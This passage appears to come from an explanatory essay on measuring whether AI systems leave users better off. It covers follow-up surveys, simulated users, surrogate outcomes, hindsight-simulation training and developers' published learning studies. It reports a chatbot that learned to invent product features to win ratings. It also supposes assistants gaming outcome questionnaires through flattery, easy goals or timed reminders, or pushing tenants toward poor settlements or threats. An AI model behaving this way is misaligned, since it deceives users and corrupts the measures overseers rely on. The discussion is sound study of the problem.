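The most direct method is to ask users later how things turned out. For example, a tenant could be asked, six weeks after the assistant wrote her letter, how much of her deposit she has got back. Her answer alone doesn't show how much the letter helped. But companies already run A/B tests, and if they randomly assign users to versions of an assistant, comparing the users' later answers can show which version served people better.

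A company doesn't need to survey every user. Suppose 100,000 tenants use an assistant, half of them with each version. If the company asks one in ten and a fifth of those reply, it gets about 1,000 answers per version. That is enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points in the share of deposits recovered. Asking everyone would let it detect a difference of just under 2 points, but would require 90,000 more messages. Neither sample would be reliable if unhappy users of one version were less likely to reply than unhappy users of the other.

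Six weeks may be long enough to find out what happened with a deposit, but someone who asked whether to leave her job may not know for a year whether the advice was good. By then the company will probably have retired the version of the AI that gave it.

### Signs in later conversations

Some users come back and mention how things went. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A developer can use a model to search for remarks like these, and for positive ones, without surveying users.

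Rare remarks are hard to count accurately. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain real regret, and a model finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Of the 288 conversations it flags, 198 are mistakes. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they would have missed anyone who opened a new conversation to complain.

Comparing two versions this way is risky because they may differ in how often people return. Users of a friendlier assistant might report more successes and more failures simply because they keep talking to it.

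### Predicting satisfaction from behaviour

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tried to estimate how satisfied people were with the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Their method, STaRS, uses the person's query, the summary and what the person did next, such as opening a page or rewording the search. A language model interprets each action, assesses whether it suggests satisfaction, then predicts the person's rating from 1 to 5.

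The same action can mean opposite things. Someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a linked page may have found the summary inadequate, or the summary may have made them curious about a related subject. The model therefore also receives the text of the page.

Its predictions correlated with people's own ratings at 0.42 in a laboratory study of 554 searches and at 0.47 on searches from a commercial search engine, where the best method adapted from ordinary web search reached 0.41. Even a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, so the method is better suited to comparing averages than to judging one person's experience.

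Even a perfect prediction of users' satisfaction would have the same faults as satisfaction itself as a measure. Wang and colleagues also tested several automatic scores for whether a summary was faithful to its sources, and in the commercial data their correlations with users' ratings were below 0.1. The scores may be poor, but users also can't easily tell when a summary makes a claim its sources don't support.

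Satisfaction ratings may not even distinguish between products. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven AI products in late 2025. Claude averaged 3.80 out of 5, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78. But only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, so the true difference between those two could be about 0.4 points either way.

Users' histories mattered much more. People whose first AI product was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who had tried another first rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and people who disliked a product may already have stopped using it. The survey also didn't check what the products had done for their users, so one could have been serving people much better than the others.

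### Simulated users

A developer can also have one language model play the user while another rates the assistant. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) checks how realistic this is using 909 real conversations in which 107 people worked on maths problems or documents with nine AI models.

With only basic instructions, the simulated users were too polite and too wordy. In maths tutoring, they averaged about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for real people. Dou and colleagues then gave each simulated user a profile based on a real person's conversation, including their message length and how they gave feedback. This cut the average message to about 24 words. The correlation between ratings from simulated and real conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than 5 dollars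 for a real one.

These correlations compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, such as those in which one model helped with the hardest maths problems. They suggest that simulated users can help rank assistants, but real people varied a great deal. In 35 per cent of the 34 pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem with the same model, only one person reached the right answer.

The study covered only single conversations, and mostly checked simulated ratings against human ratings rather than later outcomes. It also compared whether simulated and real students got the right final answer, but a right answer reached with help doesn't show that a student learned anything. Testing a simulated student a week later wouldn't show what a real student would remember, because the model playing the student may already know the maths.

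### Testing a surrogate outcome

A company whose AI helps tenants recover their deposits might count how many send their landlord a letter within a week, instead of waiting to see who gets the money back. Before relying on this surrogate, the company needs to show that sending a letter predicts recovering the deposit, and that more tenants recover their deposits because the AI led more of them to send letters.

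Suppose a trial gives 100 tenants an AI that drafts letters and gives another 100 nothing. The numbers are invented, and this AI is less useful than the one in the earlier examples.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who sent a letter within a week | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, recovered their deposit | 30 (75%) | 50 (62.5%) |
| Tenants who didn't send a letter | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, recovered their deposit | 30 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
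| All who recovered their deposit | 60 | 60 |

Without the AI, tenants who sent a letter were much more likely to get their money back, so the surrogate predicts the outcome. The AI then doubled the number of letters. If the letters themselves made the difference, the company would expect

$$80 \times 0.75 + 20 \times 0.50 = 70$$

recoveries, 10 more than without the AI. But the AI produced no extra recoveries at all. The tenants who wrote without prompting were the ones who had kept photographs and receipts, and it was this evidence that persuaded their landlords. The AI got another 40 tenants to send letters but couldn't give them evidence, so half of them recovered their deposits, just as they would have without it.

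Letters still predict recovery in the AI group, at 62.5 per cent against 50. A company that checked only this correlation after launching the AI would therefore think its surrogate was working.

Real surrogates fail in the same way. In the trial by Bastani's team, GPT-4 raised students' scores in maths practice but lowered their exam scores. In the larger Kenyan trial, the AI greatly improved experts' ratings of clinicians' notes but had little or no effect on how often treatment failed.

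To validate a surrogate, researchers should measure both the surrogate and the later outcome in several randomised trials. The surrogate is useful if the outcome changes more in trials where the AI changes the surrogate more, and changes little in trials where the surrogate stays the same. They need to repeat this from time to time, because a new model may raise the surrogate in a new way. They should also look for benefits the surrogate misses, as it would if an assistant advised tenants to phone their landlords instead of writing.

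### Mondal and Bhardwaj's proposal

Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to combine several of these methods, with trials and long-term follow-up as the standard for checking the cheaper ones. They represent what a person can do as a list of measurements, $C$, such as the quality of her decisions and how much she remembers. The AI's utility is

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}},$$

calculated separately for each kind of person, goal and setting, and for each length of time.

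The proposal has four stages. Evaluators list the people affected and their goals, choose measurements that reflect those goals, predict how the AI might change people's abilities over time, and then measure what happened. In the last stage, they also compare people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Evaluators would publish the plan before launch to stop anyone from choosing a more flattering measure afterwards.

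The word "before" in the formula can mean either of two baselines. To measure lasting change, evaluators compare a person's current ability with her earlier ability. To measure immediate assistance, they compare what she can do with and without the AI at the same point in time. Both comparisons can mislead if the AI affects how she learns, as it does for this invented junior engineer.

| Junior engineer | Tasks she can complete out of 100 |
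|---|---|
| Before she starts using AI | 50 |
| After a year of using AI, with it | 80 |
| After a year of using AI, without it | 54 |
| After a year if she had never used AI | 60 |

Her unaided ability rose by 4 points, but it would have risen by 10 if she had never used AI, so using AI left her 6 points less skilled. Comparing her work with and without AI at the end of the year gives a benefit of 26 points, although she completes only 20 more tasks than if she had never used it. This comparison makes the AI look more useful the more it weakens her skills. Mondal and Bhardwaj's comparison with people working alone would solve the problem if those people had gone without AI all year.

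Nobody has yet shown that the whole framework works. Its main example is the imagined company with 5,000 engineers, where the assistant's weighted score is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security. Mondal and Bhardwaj also imagine a simulated junior engineer that takes nine days of computing to predict a 23 per cent loss of unaided skill, while a real study would take a year. They take seriously the objection that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the AI it is testing, and would require developers to check it against real outcomes first. Data on those outcomes is slow and expensive to collect, and the simulation is meant to let developers collect it less often. Still, one good long study could support many quick tests, if its results carried over to newer models.

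### Training on later judgements

A developer could also train an assistant on what people report weeks later, instead of on their thumbs-up. But each tenant receives only one letter, and much of what happens next has nothing to do with it. Of every 100 tenants, 60 would report a good outcome even with a useless letter, and 70 would with the letter in the earlier examples. Developers would need hundreds of reports on each kind of letter to tell them apart reliably.

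Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait by simulating the consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In their main example, a chatbot advises a shopper choosing between three products whose features only the chatbot can see.

During training, a simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy. A language model then simulates the result, such as the shopper discovering that the new television lacks the 8K screen they wanted. A model playing the shopper compares two such experiences, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better one. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that led to the preferred experience.

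For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained another chatbot on judgements made before the shopper learned the result. During training, its satisfaction ratings rose while the shoppers' real outcomes got worse. It learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then tested versions of both chatbots on 200 people, who each had a requirement to meet. Buyers rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to return the item.

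| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real outcome, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The outcome score was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. The immediate ratings barely differed, so a company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people much better.

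The consequences were unusually easy to simulate because a product list shows whether a television has an 8K screen, but no list shows how a landlord will react to a letter. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight can help even when the simulation contains errors, because the chatbot can't gain by misleading the shopper about a result that is simulated independently of what it said. But the chatbot can still learn the simulation's mistakes. If the simulation wrongly showed landlords giving in to threats, training would teach the chatbot to write threatening letters.

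Participants in the human test also saw the consequences within minutes, and those who bought nothing got no new information, so someone whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable purchase had no reason to lower their rating. Hindsight also can't correct a person's judgement if the AI has changed their standards, as with Alice, who came to be content with eating badly.

Later work also uses simulation to show what could have happened otherwise. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains AI agents in simulated businesses. It replays a business's history up to a chosen morning, then lets the agent continue in four different ways, with the same chance events each time. Researchers can then compare outcomes that nobody could observe together in real life, though the comparison is only as accurate as the simulation.

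*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how a user will reply to each draft, for example by accepting it or asking for a correction. A simulated user replies to the drafts the assistant discarded. This could spare people some rounds of correction, but the user's next reply usually comes too early to show whether the finished work helped.

### When the questionnaire becomes the target

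Outcome questionnaires can lose their value once developers train on them, for the same reason thumbs-up clicks can. Suppose a six-week questionnaire measures benefit plus some misreporting. Benefit has a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier arithmetic, but misreporting is independent of it and has a standard deviation of only 0.5. For an answer 2 standard deviations above average, the expected benefit is then 1.79, about twice the 0.89 from selecting on approval.

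That advantage depends on misreporting staying small. If training leads the AI to influence what people write in the questionnaire, misreporting may come to vary as much as appeal did, with a standard deviation of 2. The expected benefit would then fall back to 0.89.

An assistant could raise its scores without doing more good. For example, it could tell people how well they are coping, encourage them to set easy goals, or remind them of its help just before the questionnaire arrives. It could learn to do these things without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever happened to precede high scores.

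Replacing opinions with records removes only some of these routes. If an assistant were trained on whether tenants recovered their deposits within six weeks, and any payment counted as success, it might urge them to accept a quick, poor settlement. If only full repayment counted, it might encourage them to take weak claims to court. A tenant could also recover her deposit by threatening a landlord whose reference she needs for her next flat.

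Developers can keep some of the outcomes they measure out of training and use them as checks. If scores on the training questionnaire keep rising while bank records or tests of unaided skill don't improve, the questionnaire has probably stopped measuring whether the AI helps. Having someone outside the company choose and control these checks would be safer still, because a developer that repeatedly picks the version with the best results on a private test is also optimizing for that test.

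### What developers measure and publish

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It said it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Return visits are ambiguous, because someone who has become dependent may come back every day, while a tenant whose dispute is over has no reason to. OpenAI notes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

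OpenAI has published most about learning. Its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a trial of study mode, a version of ChatGPT designed to guide students instead of just answering. The trial involved more than 300 university students. Those offered study mode scored roughly 15 per cent higher in a microeconomics exam than those using ordinary online resources, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. The trial didn't show whether the gain lasted.

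OpenAI then announced a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford. AI graders score moments in students' conversations and track how each student changes over time. The suite also gives students established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and can include exam results. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expressed scepticism about a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. Exam results and tests designed by others would partly answer this criticism, but scores from OpenAI's own graders wouldn't. OpenAI also plans to use the results to improve its models, which could turn the suite's measures into targets.

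The suite's largest test is in Estonia, where OpenAI planned to study nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 through the national programme AI Leap. Apolitical reports that 7,700 students had activated accounts by March 2026, and just under half used the learning app each week. By November there were still no learning results, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's later report on education. The 182 students surveyed gave the app 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction. The app asks students questions instead of giving them answers, so they could be learning well despite the middling rating.

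The Korean summary also reports that OpenAI accepts that use and satisfaction aren't evidence of learning, and advises governments to commission independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse. In March, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted that no long-term study had shown how generative AI affects learning. OpenAI has since published another randomised study, with Bocconi University, of more than 1,000 students. *Better answers, broader thinking* reports that students given access to ChatGPT produced better work on a university assignment. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show what the students could later do alone.

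OpenAI's main published evidence on emotional effects comes from its work with MIT, which included the four-week loneliness trial and an analysis of survey answers from more than 4,000 users. The New York Times reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before this work.

Anthropic's study by Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm in conversations rather than actual outcomes. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowering potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed, people had come to trust AI more, or different people were leaving ratings. Google has gone further for one use of AI, tutoring, by testing with Eedi whether pupils could solve new problems afterwards.

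### Privacy and the burden on users

To learn whether advice worked, a company has to connect a conversation with something that happened later, which usually means tracking the person. Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio that summarises patterns across many conversations, so the researchers didn't need to read private messages. This protects users, but the researchers analysed only single transcripts, so they couldn't follow anyone over time.

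OpenAI's learning suite uses data with identifying details removed, but it still has to link each student's records from month to month. Such records can reveal a lot about someone even without a name. According to Apolitical, Estonian students who tried the app appreciated that their conversations weren't used to train the model. Promises like this may make people more willing to take part, but they also rule out training on those conversations. AI Leap has published an independent analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics of the programme's risks, including those from data use and technology partners.

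Follow-up messages can themselves cause harm. A notification asking whether someone has left her husband could put her in danger if he sees it. It would be safer to ask during the conversation whether she wants a follow-up, and let her choose when and where it arrives. The company could then store her reply to the follow-up with a random code and the version of the assistant she used, and delete the link to her account. Some of the people at greatest risk would still refuse, so the results would underrepresent them.

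Even harmless questions take up people's time. If a question takes a minute to answer, asking 100,000 tenants could take up to about 1,700 hours of their time, and asking one in ten would reduce that to about 170. The company could also ask each tenant only one of several questions, chosen at random. When the recipient isn't the user, someone else may have to ask, as Penda did when it phoned its patients.
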